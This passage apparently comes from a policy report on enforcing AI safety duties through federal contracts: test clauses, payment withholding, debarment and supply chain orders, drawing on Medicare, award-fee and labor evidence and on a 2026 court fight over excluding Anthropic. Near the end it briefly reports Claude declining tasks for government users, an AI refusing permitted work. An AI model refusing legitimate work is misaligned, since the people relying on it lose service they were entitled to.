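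For nearly a decade, defense contractors judged and attested to their own compliance with security requirements. By the end of 2017, contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified defense information had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as controlling who can log in, encrypting data and keeping records of activity. A firm with gaps could satisfy the contract by writing a plan to close them.

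In 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use basic security measures such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. The department's contracting offices had no process for checking, before awarding a contract, whether a firm met the requirements.

From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves and file the result. A firm starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, so the lowest possible score is minus 203. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense contractors, commissioned by the security firm CyberSheath, 87 percent reported a score below 70. CyberSheath sells help with compliance and gains from alarming numbers, so the exact share is somewhat doubtful. Still, the contractors reported these scores themselves, five years after the deadline, and firms rarely score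 their own work too harshly. The Inspector General, who had no commercial interest in the result, found the same kind of failure.

The break-even calculation predicts this, because the security measures cost money every year and the chance that anyone would check was close to zero. The Justice Department has since won fraud settlements over false cybersecurity claims, but only from a few contractors.

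The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has appeared in new contracts since November 10, 2025. It has three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The firm checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
- Level 2 covers sensitive information and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Some firms may still assess themselves, but most need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years.
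- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programs, and government assessors do the checking.

At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the firm still complies. A Level 2 firm that scores at least 80 percent and has no critical gaps can receive a conditional certificate, and then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. The executive order instead allows a "reasonable period" for fixes, with no set end date.

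The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The rule set November 10, 2026 as the start of the second phase, in which outside certification becomes a normal condition of award for contracts that involve sensitive information. The Defense Department expected roughly 77,000 firms to need an outside Level 2 certificate, but fewer than a thousand had one when the program entered contracts. The department estimated that certification would cost a small firm about $105,000 per three-year cycle, excluding the security measures themselves, which it assumed firms had already paid for.

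CMMC is too new for anyone to know whether certification reduces break-ins, and it has weaknesses as a model for AI. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, an arrangement Weil criticized for AI auditors. A certificate lasts three years, while an AI vendor may replace its model every few months. The certificate could cover the vendor's testing procedures, but each new version would need its own safety test. Assessors also work from an agreed list of 110 requirements, and AI safety has no comparably precise list.

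Congress has nonetheless begun to extend the approach to AI. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing programs such as CMMC. The framework concerns threats such as stolen models and tampered training data. It could lead to outside checks on how well a developer guards its model, but it would not establish whether the model is safe to use. The section needs further rules before it binds any contractor.

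### The testing duty, redrafted

Suppose the benefits contract now provides that the vendor "shall use reasonable efforts to test the system before each update and shall promptly report serious failures". A checkable version could run as follows:

1. An update is any change to the model, its instructions or its decision thresholds. Each version has a number, which the system records with every decision.
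2. The vendor runs the tests listed in an annex, and delivers the full results and the new version to the agency at least ten working days before release.
3. An independent evaluator, chosen and paid by the agency, runs the new version on 2,000 past applications that caseworkers have decided twice. Half come from people who qualify. The vendor never sees these cases.
4. The version passes if it refuses no more than 20 of the 1,000 people who qualify and approves no more than 50 of the 1,000 who do not.
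5. The evaluator sends a signed report to the contracting officer within five working days. The vendor may release the version only after the contracting officer accepts the report in writing.
6. Each monthly invoice lists every version in use and the accepted report for each. Accurate listing is material to payment.
7. A serious failure is a fault that wrongly refuses or delays ten or more applicants. The vendor reports it in writing within 72 hours of the time any of its employees learns of it.

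If the vendor releases an untested update, its version number appears in the decision records without a matching report, and an agency employee can find the mismatch by comparing two lists. The limit on wrong approvals stops the vendor from passing by approving everyone. Reporting of serious failures is harder to verify, because a vendor can deny having known about them. The agency can have caseworkers redo 200 randomly chosen refusals each month and ask the vendor about any pattern it did not report.

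The test is also more reliable with more hidden cases. A version that wrongly refuses 4 percent of qualified people, twice the limit, would refuse about 40 of the 1,000 on average and pass less than once in a thousand attempts. If the agency used only 100 qualified cases and allowed two wrong refusals, the same version would pass 23 percent of the time. With 1,000 cases, a version with a true rate of exactly 2 percent would pass slightly more than half the time, so the vendor has a reason to aim well below the limit.

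The limit is a policy choice. If 30,000 of the 40,000 applicants qualify, a 2 percent error rate means 600 people wrongly refused, who will need a quick way to appeal. Testing on past applications also reveals only the kinds of error that would have affected past applicants, and the evaluator should replace the test cases regularly because they may leak. A similar term for dangerous capabilities would be harder to write, because there is no set of past catastrophes with known right answers, and experts disagree about where to set the pass mark.

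The vendor will probably ask for a deadline for the agency too, so that a slow official can't hold up an update indefinitely. That is fair, but the contract shouldn't treat a missed deadline as acceptance, because an agency without enough staff to read the reports would then be relying on the vendor's word again.

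## Withholding payment

Under the redrafted benefits contract, each monthly invoice must list the versions of the system in use and an accepted test report for each. If the March invoice lists a version that has no report, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, gives the agency several ways to respond, most of which begin with withholding payment.

### From rejection to termination

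The contracting officer, who signs and enforces contracts for the agency, can take these steps in order and stop as soon as the vendor puts the problem right:

1. Inspect the work. The agency may test the service before accepting it. If it finds a defect after acceptance, it has to act within a reasonable time, so a late inspection weakens every later step.
2. Reject work that does not meet the contract. The vendor must redo it at no extra charge. An invoice that lacks a required document is not a "proper invoice", and the agency should return it within seven days. The usual 30-day deadline for payment starts only when a proper invoice arrives.
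3. Reduce the price or withhold payment. The vendor can't redo March's decisions, because applicants have already received them. The agency can accept the service at a permanently lower price, or hold the money until the vendor supplies the missing report.
4. Send a cure notice. This letter names the failure and normally gives the vendor at least ten days to fix it.
5. Terminate for default, which commercial contracts call termination for cause. The vendor loses the remaining work and may owe the extra cost of buying the service elsewhere.
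6. Answer the vendor's claim. A vendor that wants its money can file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The contracting officer has 60 days to decide it or, if it exceeds $100,000, to set a date for a decision. The vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and any money it wins carries interest from the day the officer received the claim.

The vendor normally has to keep working during the dispute. But if the agency terminates the contract for default, the government has to prove that the vendor defaulted. If it can't, the court treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the agency owes the vendor for its work and the reasonable costs of stopping. A contracting officer who wants to withhold payment safely therefore needs dated records of the inspection, the rejection and the vendor's reply.

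### A graduated withhold

Defense contracts already have a rule for withholding part of a payment over weaknesses in a contractor's "business systems", such as the accounting, purchasing and cost-estimating systems that the Defense Department relies on when it pays the contractor's bills. A weak accounting system doesn't prove that any particular bill is wrong, just as a skipped test doesn't prove that an AI system is making mistakes, but in both cases the government can no longer trust what it is buying.

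The contracting officer first tells the contractor about the deficiency, considers the reply and makes a final decision in writing. The officer then chooses which contracts to withhold payments from. Under the clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the government may withhold at most 5 percent of each payment for deficiencies in one system and 10 percent for deficiencies in several. The current version keeps those limits but requires a "material weakness" where the older one required a "significant deficiency".

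According to GovCWiki's *DFARS 252.242-7005 Contractor Business System*, the officer can cut the withholding to 2 percent after accepting the contractor's plan to fix the problem, but the original rate returns if the contractor doesn't follow the plan. If officials take more than 90 days to evaluate the correction, they must halve the remaining withholding. The contractor gets all the money back once it has fixed everything.

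Agencies could use most of this rule in AI contracts. It fixes the percentage in advance, so the officer only has to decide whether the deficiency exists. The 90-day limit protects the contractor from agency delays, and the drop to 2 percent rewards the contractor for starting on a credible fix.

Refunding the withheld money weakens the incentive to test. On the benefits contract, 5 percent is $50,000 an invoice. If the agency withheld that much all year and released it with the December invoice, a vendor that borrows at 10 percent would lose about $27,500 in interest, while testing costs $600,000 a year. The vendor could skip its tests until December, start testing then and collect everything. So a refundable withhold mostly affects firms that are short of cash.

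### Fixed-price and subscription contracts

The defense rule covers progress payments, payments for reaching performance milestones, and interim payments on contracts that reimburse costs or pay by the hour. It doesn't cover fixed-price contracts for finished commercial services, which is how agencies usually buy AI. Under those contracts, the agency has only the general right to reject nonconforming work, plus any rights the contract adds.

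Whether the agency can withhold payment then depends largely on how the contract defines the work. If the vendor promises only access to a screening system, the agency owes the full price once the vendor provides access, even if the vendor never ran the tests. The contract therefore needs to require the vendor to deliver a test report. It could also list testing separately on the invoice, at $50,000 a month. A vendor that skipped the tests would then lose only the amount it had saved.

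Agencies have less room to withhold payment for subscriptions. Federal law generally forbids paying for work before it is done, but agencies commonly pay for a year of software at the start, as private customers do. If the agency paid the benefits vendor $12 million in January, it would have nothing to withhold until the renewal and would have to ask for money back. GSA's power to suspend an AI product doesn't help with this unless the contract also promises a refund for the suspended days. Paying at the end of each quarter would preserve some leverage, but no payment schedule preserves much when the price is $1 per agency.

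### Medicare's ambulance rides

The best evidence on withholding payment comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares a payment gate, a check that suppliers must pass before they are paid, with lawsuits against suppliers that had already been paid.

Patients with failing kidneys usually visit a dialysis center three times a week to have their blood cleaned. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient has no other safe way to travel. Some companies billed Medicare for carrying patients who could have gone by car. Between 2003 and 2017 Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency ambulance rides for dialysis patients. The monthly number of rides more than tripled from 2003 to 2014, while the number of patients grew by 54 percent.

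The Justice Department brought 43 criminal cases over such rides. Eliason and colleagues also found 26 civil suits, some of them brought by whistleblowers. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization for repeated rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Companies had to submit documents showing the patient's medical need and get approval before Medicare would pay. Medicare extended the requirement to five more states and the District of Columbia in January 2016, and to the whole country by August 2022.

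The gate and the lawsuits arrived in different places at different times, so the researchers could use unaffected areas as a comparison group. They tracked the 94 federal court districts monthly, from two years before each change to two years after.

| Change in a district | Medicare payments over the next two years | Rides over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization begins | Down 68 percent | Down about 60 percent |
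| First criminal case | Down 19 percent | Down 24 percent |
| First civil case | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The paper's text describes the 68 percent as a fall in rides, but its main table gives that figure for payments, and the estimate for rides works out to about 60 percent. *Ambulance Taxis*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, also reports that spending fell by roughly two-thirds. By either measure, prior authorization had several times the effect of a criminal case. The estimate for civil suits is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a fifth, but even that would be far smaller than the fall from prior authorization.

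The change does not seem to have harmed patients. Eliason and colleagues could rule out a fall as small as 0.6 percent in monthly dialysis sessions, and they found no rise in hospital stays or deaths. The same was true of patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the change. Patients who still rode by ambulance afterwards were sicker on average, as one would expect if the change mainly stopped unnecessary rides.

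The researchers' first explanation for the weak effect of lawsuits is that many firms could not pay. In the 27 cases where they could find the amount recovered, the government had collected 51 percent of what defendants owed, and in 11 of those cases it had collected less than 20 percent. An ambulance company could spend the money and close. Prison can punish defendants who have no money, which may be why criminal cases worked better than civil ones. Nearly all the firms that faced criminal charges shut down, while civil suits had almost no effect on whether the accused firm stayed in business.

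The other explanation is that firms were unlikely to be caught. From 2007 to 2014 the government pursued 28 firms in criminal cases and 44 in civil ones, or 2.4 percent and 3.8 percent of the roughly 1,150 firms that may have billed for fraudulent rides. The firms it pursued had each received about $5.4 million from Medicare. Allowing for the small chance of a case and the poor recoveries, Eliason and colleagues put the expected financial cost of fraud at about $72,000 per firm. Ignoring the risk of prison, fraud was therefore profitable for any firm with a profit margin above 1.4 percent. Eliason also told the David Eccles School of Business that most investigators see too few health care fraud cases to become experts.

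Prior authorization avoided both problems because the firm never received the money. Medicare denied 65 percent of requests in 2015. The number of companies offering these rides fell by about a quarter, and fraud became unprofitable even for firms that would never be prosecuted. Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running the system nationwide would cost $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. Eliason and colleagues estimate that prior authorization cut spending by more than $300 million in its first two years in the pilot states.

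Firms faced the threat of prosecution everywhere throughout the study, so the study measured the effect of adding prior authorization to fraud law and can't show how prior authorization would work without that threat. Part of the fall in payments was also automatic, since refusing to pay a bill reduces spending whether or not the firm behaves better. The fall in rides is better evidence that firms changed their behavior.

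### Applying the gate to AI

Lawsuits are weak against the benefits vendor for the same two reasons they were weak against ambulance companies. The vendor has only $3 million to lose, and few people could notice a skipped test. These are good reasons to check before payment.

However, Medicare's reviewers had a simpler question to answer. They applied an existing rule to decide whether one patient could travel safely by other means, and a doctor's office could supply records showing whether the patient was bedridden. A safety requirement for AI concerns thousands of future decisions by a system that may change every few weeks, so even an honest test report can miss an important failure.

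Under the redrafted contract, officials only have to check whether each version number has an accepted report. The agency makes the hard judgment, how good the hidden test is, when it designs the test. Such a test is harder to write for dangerous capabilities, so officials would be paying on the basis of a report whose meaning experts dispute.

Medicare also had enough suppliers that patients still got to dialysis after a quarter of the ambulance firms disappeared. If an agency has only one screening vendor and that vendor stops work, the people who need benefits wait. The agency must also be willing to refuse requests. Medicare turned down most of them in the first year, using trained reviewers who did little else. An agency that approves every report by default would gain little from making payment depend on approval.

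### Hospital infections

Medicare has also refused to pay for poor care, with much less success. In October 2008 it stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating certain conditions, including some infections, that patients acquired during their stay. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) compared infection rates at 398 hospitals before and after the change and found no measurable effect. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, had been falling before 2008 and kept falling at the same pace.

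Waters, Daniels and colleagues reached a more favorable result in *Effect of medicare's nonpayment for hospital-acquired conditions* (2015), using data from 1,381 hospitals. After the policy began, the trend in central-line infections improved by 11 percent and the trend in urinary infections from catheters by 10 percent. Falls and pressure sores did not improve. Waters and colleagues point out that hospitals had strong evidence on how to prevent the infections but less on how to prevent falls and pressure sores. A payment rule can push a firm to use methods it already knows, but it can't supply new ones. This is a reason to tie an AI vendor's payment to running specified tests rather than to never making a serious mistake.

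The two studies' findings on infections conflict, and neither could compare hospitals under the policy with similar hospitals outside it, since the policy began everywhere at once. Any effect was small, perhaps because Medicare withheld only the extra payment for the complication and still paid for the rest of the stay. *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment Program on HACs* (Mathias, 2017) summarizes a study that found larger declines in some complications at hospitals that relied more on Medicare. The pattern was uneven, but it fits the break-even reasoning, because a firm that depends on one payer has more to lose when that payer withholds money.

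Medicare later tried a larger sanction. Since October 2014 it has cut all Medicare payments by 1 percent at the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on such conditions, which costs them more than $300 million a year in total. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) found no significant effect on infections after hysterectomies and colon surgery. Gai warns that billing codes identify these infections poorly, and the main analysis covers only the program's first year. The program's design also weakens the incentive. A hospital that improves can still be penalized if enough others improve more, so it can't know in advance how safe it must be to avoid the penalty.

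### Award fees

The Pentagon had even less success with award fees, which are bonuses that contractors earn only if officials judge that they performed well. On many contracts the award fee is the contractor's only profit, so losing it should hurt, but officials seldom withheld the money.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a sample of 93 defense contracts with award or incentive fees. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) estimated that the median contractor had received 90 percent of the available award fee, and that the Department of Defense had paid about $8 billion in award fees in total, regardless of results. Contractors received 70 percent or less of the fee in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

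Four troubled programs show the pattern:

| Program | Research and development cost over baseline | Award fee paid to the main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41 percent | 85 percent |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47 percent | 91 percent |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30 percent | 100 percent |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | Nearly 100 percent | 74 percent |

The Joint Strike Fighter's 100 percent reflects a practice called rollover, in which officials move an unearned fee into a later period and let the contractor try again. GAO estimated that about half of award-fee contracts used rollover, which gave contractors another chance at $669 million. Officials argued that it preserved their leverage by keeping money at stake. But in the periods when they used it, they rolled over an average of 86 percent of the unearned fee, so a contractor could expect another chance at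 most of the money it had lost.

The criteria were often subjective as well. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the fee, or $28 million, depended on criteria such as the contractor's responsiveness and the quality of its proposals. Judging a safety requirement by whether the vendor "cooperates well" on testing would invite the same generosity.

After cost increases and delays in the Airborne Laser program, during which the contractor had received 95 percent of its fee, the Missile Defense Agency tied the next $73.6 million to a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and received none of that money, but the agency still didn't get a working laser on time. GAO found similar problems with incentive fees, which a formula cuts automatically, leaving officials little to decide. Contractors overran the target price, or expected to, on about half of the 27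 contracts it reviewed. Automatic rules solve the problem of officials who are reluctant to withhold payment, but they don't help a contractor that can't do the work. They are therefore better suited to a duty like testing, which any competent vendor can perform if it spends the money.

A stricter federal rule in 2009 let contractors earn at most half the available fee for satisfactory work and nothing for unsatisfactory work (Nextgov, *New rule targets award fees*, 2009). In a follow-up audit that year, GAO estimated that no longer routinely offering second chances to earn missed fees would save more than $450 million on 50 defense contracts. But most of the agencies it reviewed still allowed second chances, and one Department of Homeland Security contractor earned back all of a fee it had first failed to earn.

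### Why officials pay anyway

Lack of training doesn't explain the generosity. In GAO's 2005 survey, officials on 94 percent of the contracts considered their guidance adequate, and on 88 percent of award-fee contracts, evaluation board members had received training.

A more likely reason is that agencies depend on their contractors. The Pentagon could not buy the Joint Strike Fighter from anyone else, and a benefits agency that has built its procedures around one vendor's system may need a year to replace it. Urgency makes this worse, since applicants need decisions this month and the missing test concerns a harm that may never happen. Withholding also creates work for the official, who has to document the failure, answer the contractor's letters and perhaps defend the decision before a board, while still needing the contractor's help every day.

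An official loses nothing personally by paying a contractor. Eliason and colleagues make this point about Medicare, where the stolen money didn't come out of the budget of anyone responsible for catching the theft. Giving a contractor a harsh rating can also reflect badly on the program that chose and supervised it.

The contractor also has reasons to disregard a small withhold. GAO cites studies going back to the 1960s that found incentive fees did not control costs, partly because contractors care about more than profit on the current job. Winning the next contract can matter more. A written record of failure that later buyers will read may therefore worry a contractor more than a 5 percent deduction.

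An auditor can see officials' reluctance to withhold payment in the contract file. In an AI contract, the signs would include invoices that officials approved without an accepted test report, cure notices with deadlines that keep moving, contract changes that drop a test after the vendor has missed it, and a high performance rating in the same month as a serious failure. Such a file can hurt the government later, because a contractor accused of fraud can argue that the government knew about the violation and paid anyway.

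The contract can fix some of this by making withholding the default. The clause can require withholding whenever a report is missing and allow a waiver only if a senior official outside the program signs a written reason.

### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations recovered part of the roughly A$440,000 it had paid Deloitte for a report that contained AI errors. The report reviewed a computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte produced a corrected version in October, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's findings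 and recommendations still held.

This was a refund after acceptance, much like recovering money from an ambulance company, but Deloitte could easily afford the sum and wanted more government work. The errors were also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up a reference. When an AI system wrongly refuses one qualified applicant in 25, no single decision contains an error that is so easy to check.

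The department accepted the report after its own checks missed the errors. A contract for similar work could delay the last installment until someone independent of the supplier has checked the references, which would take perhaps a day or two. The refund is weak evidence about deterrence, because the bad publicity almost certainly cost Deloitte more than losing the installment did.

### What the benefits vendor would lose

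Suppose the vendor spends $900,000 a month running the screening system, including $50,000 for tests, and holds all of its $3 million in assets as cash. Its profit is $100,000 a month if it runs the tests. Skipping them raises that to $150,000 until the agency reacts.

| | Withhold 5 percent | Withhold 10 percent | Withhold the whole invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per month | $50,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
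| Monthly cash flow of a vendor that skips tests | $100,000 | $50,000 | Minus $850,000 |
| Cost to the vendor if the agency returns the money after a year | $27,500 in interest | $55,000 in interest | Out of cash in the fourth month |
| Yearly result of skipping tests if the agency keeps the money | No gain or loss | $600,000 worse off than testing | Out of cash in the fourth month |
| Effect on the agency | Service continues | Service continues, with less room for the vendor to absorb other costs | Service probably stops unless the vendor complies quickly |

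A 5 percent deduction at best cancels what the vendor saves by skipping, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. At 10 percent, the vendor loses money by skipping if the agency catches it more than half the time, and comparing version numbers with reports should catch it much more often than that.

American courts generally refuse to enforce contract penalties, so the permanent deduction has to approximate the agency's loss. If caseworkers must recheck the month's roughly 3,300 decisions by hand at $30 each, the cost is about $100,000, which supports a 10 percent deduction. The agency should write down that calculation before it signs the contract.

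Withholding the whole invoice works well for a few days but is too dangerous to continue for months. The contract can let the vendor end the hold immediately by going back to the last version that passed testing. Applicants then get decisions from a tested system, the vendor is paid its invoice less the 10 percent deduction for the time the untested version ran, and the vendor holds back the new version until its test report is ready. A vendor that tests each version before using it would never face the hold, and one that made an honest mistake would lose little more than the deduction.

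If the vendor refuses to go back, the agency needs another way to handle the applications. At an hour each, 3,300 applications a month would occupy about 21 caseworkers. An agency that hasn't arranged for those caseworkers or a second vendor will find it very hard to withhold payment.

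## Excluding a supplier

An agency that has a second vendor ready can stop buying from a firm instead of only withholding payment. In some cases, it can also make other agencies and contractors stop buying from it.

### Suspension and debarment

Debarment applies across every federal executive agency and usually lasts no more than three years. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency's debarring official can impose it after a conviction or civil judgment for an offense such as fraud, bribery or tax evasion. Without either, the official needs evidence that the firm more likely than not did something serious, such as willfully breaking a contract or repeatedly performing badly. The official could probably debar a benefits vendor that hid a year of skipped tests, but not one that filed a single report late.

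The official sends the firm a notice with reasons, and the firm has 30 days to answer. It loses access to new contracts from the day of the notice, before it has answered. Suspension is a faster, temporary form of exclusion used during an investigation. It requires only "adequate evidence" and an immediate need to act, and it normally ends after 12 months, or 18 at most, unless legal proceedings begin.

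The regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish. A firm that has replaced the responsible managers and fixed its procedures can therefore argue that it is now safe to deal with. Large contractors often settle by agreeing to such changes. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP accepted five years of safety and ethics requirements with an independent auditor. A court judgment could have taken more money from BP but would not by itself have required an auditor.

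Exclusion is rare. More than 100,000 firms sell to the government each year, but the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee counted only about 480 suspensions and 1,330 debarments in fiscal 2018, including those of individuals and grant recipients. Agencies may let a debarred firm finish its current contracts, and an agency head can waive the ban for a compelling reason, so exclusion is a weak threat to a supplier that the government can't replace.

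### Supply chain orders

The government can issue a supply chain order against a supplier because of a security risk, without finding misconduct. Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018, when officials were worried about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecommunications equipment. The act created a council of agencies that can recommend an order against a supplier, and lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. A 2010 law, now section 3252 of the defense title of the US Code, gives the Defense Secretary a narrower power over national security systems.

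| Route | Who decides | Grounds | When the firm can respond | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | An agency official | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need | Within 30 days after it starts | All executive agencies |
| Debarment | An agency official | A conviction, a civil judgment or a serious failure | Within 30 days of the notice | All executive agencies |
| Council order, 2018 act | The Homeland Security or Defense Secretary, or the Director of National Intelligence | Supply chain risk | Within 30 days of the council's notice | The agencies that the order covers |
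| Single-agency order, 2018 act | The head of the agency | Supply chain risk that milder measures can't reasonably reduce | Before the order, unless the matter is urgent | That agency and its contractors |
| Section 3252 | The Defense Secretary | Risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | No hearing under the statute | Defense national security systems |

Officials had seldom used these powers before 2026. The first order through the council route came in September 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called the 2018 act "rarely used" in describing the Anthropic case.

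### How exclusion reaches other customers

Withholding payment on an invoice affects only the agency and the vendor, but excluding a vendor also affects any company that might use its product in something sold to the government. Prime contractors, which contract directly with the government, may not give a debarred firm a subcontract above $45,000 unless the item is an ordinary off-the-shelf product or they have a compelling reason.

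Suppose the benefits vendor's contract is up for renewal and the agency debars the vendor for three years. The vendor makes a profit of $1.2 million a year on the contract, so debarment would cost it $3.6 million, more than the $3 million in assets that a court could take. The break-even probability for a year of skipped tests is then about 17 percent. If the vendor earns another $1.2 million a year as a subcontractor on other federal projects, the loss doubles and the break-even probability falls to about 8 percent. Private customers may also leave if they see the vendor on the public list of excluded firms.

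Exclusion matters most for frontier developers. Government sales are too small a share of their revenue for withheld payments to hurt them, but many of their business customers also sell to the government, and those customers may avoid an excluded supplier to spare themselves trouble.

### Do firms change in order to stay eligible?

The longest record of enforcing rules by excluding suppliers comes from hiring. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, banned discrimination by federal contractors and required them to take "affirmative action". Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a yearly plan with goals for hiring women and minorities. A Labor Department office reviewed a small share of these contractors. It could ask for debarment, which bars a company from federal contracts, but almost never did.

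The economist Conrad Miller studied the effect in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), using workforce reports that large employers filed with the government between 1978 and 2004. Workplaces became contractors in different years, so Miller could compare those that had just come under the rules with similar ones that had not. Five years after a workplace first became a contractor, the rules had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

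The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor and the duty lapsed. Miller argues that the rules pushed employers to screen applicants better, and that firms had no reason to abandon a better method. Firms choose whether to seek federal work, so another change at the same time could account for part of the rise, but that would not easily explain why the growth continued after the contracts ended.

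The effect was modest, and it may not persist in the same way for AI. An employer that has learned to judge applicants better can keep doing so at little cost. The benefits vendor, however, would save $600,000 a year by stopping its tests, so it would probably stop when the contract ended. One-time investments, such as the test set and the software that runs it, might last.

Eligibility rules have much less effect when officials ignore violations. In *Assessments and Citations of Federal Labor Law Violations by Selected Federal Contractors* (2010), GAO examined the largest penalties and back-pay assessments from fiscal 2005 to 2009. Almost two-thirds of the 50 largest wage-and-hour cases, and almost 40 percent of the 50 largest workplace safety penalties, involved companies that later won new federal contracts. Contracting officers are supposed to check that a firm has a record of integrity,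 but they had little usable information about labor violations, and they had projects to deliver.

President Obama tried to fix this in 2014 with an order that made bidders disclose labor violations. A federal judge in Texas blocked most of it in October 2016, and Congress repealed the rules the next year, so nobody learned whether disclosure would have changed the awards. The contractors Miller studied all had the same duty and had to file a plan each year, whereas in the cases GAO examined, exclusion depended on an official choosing to use a violation against a bidder.

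### The Anthropic dispute

The best-known exclusion of an AI supplier punished a developer for keeping restrictions on its product rather than for lacking them. Most of the facts below come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

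In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

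Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, thought the limits would give a private company a veto over military operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. News reports linked the operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

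On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no firm doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with the company. On March 3 he signed the formal determination, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

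Hegseth relied on both section 3252 and the 2018 act, and Congress sends challenges under the two laws to different courts. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

### Two courts, opposite results

Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to pause the exclusion under the 2018 act and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

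| Question | D.C. Circuit majority (2018 act) | California court (section 3252) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk? | Any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive | An adversary who may covertly sabotage or subvert a system |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Yes, through the training of each new version | Not after deployment, and the department tests each new version first |
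| Did officials consider milder steps? | They could choose a clean break over a slow review of every use | The record contains no such review |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | Yes, after the exclusion, and it lost; any earlier error did no harm | No |
| Why did officials act? | Anthropic refused an essential contract term | They wanted to make an example of a public critic |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 covers an "adversary", and the 2018 act covers any person. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Katsas wrote that the test under the broader definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no back door or kill switch. Katsas answered that the department can't keep using old models forever, and that Anthropic decides how each new one behaves. *Appeals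 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had also declined tasks for government users. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" by the words near it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that the law's legislative history points to a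 narrower set of threats.

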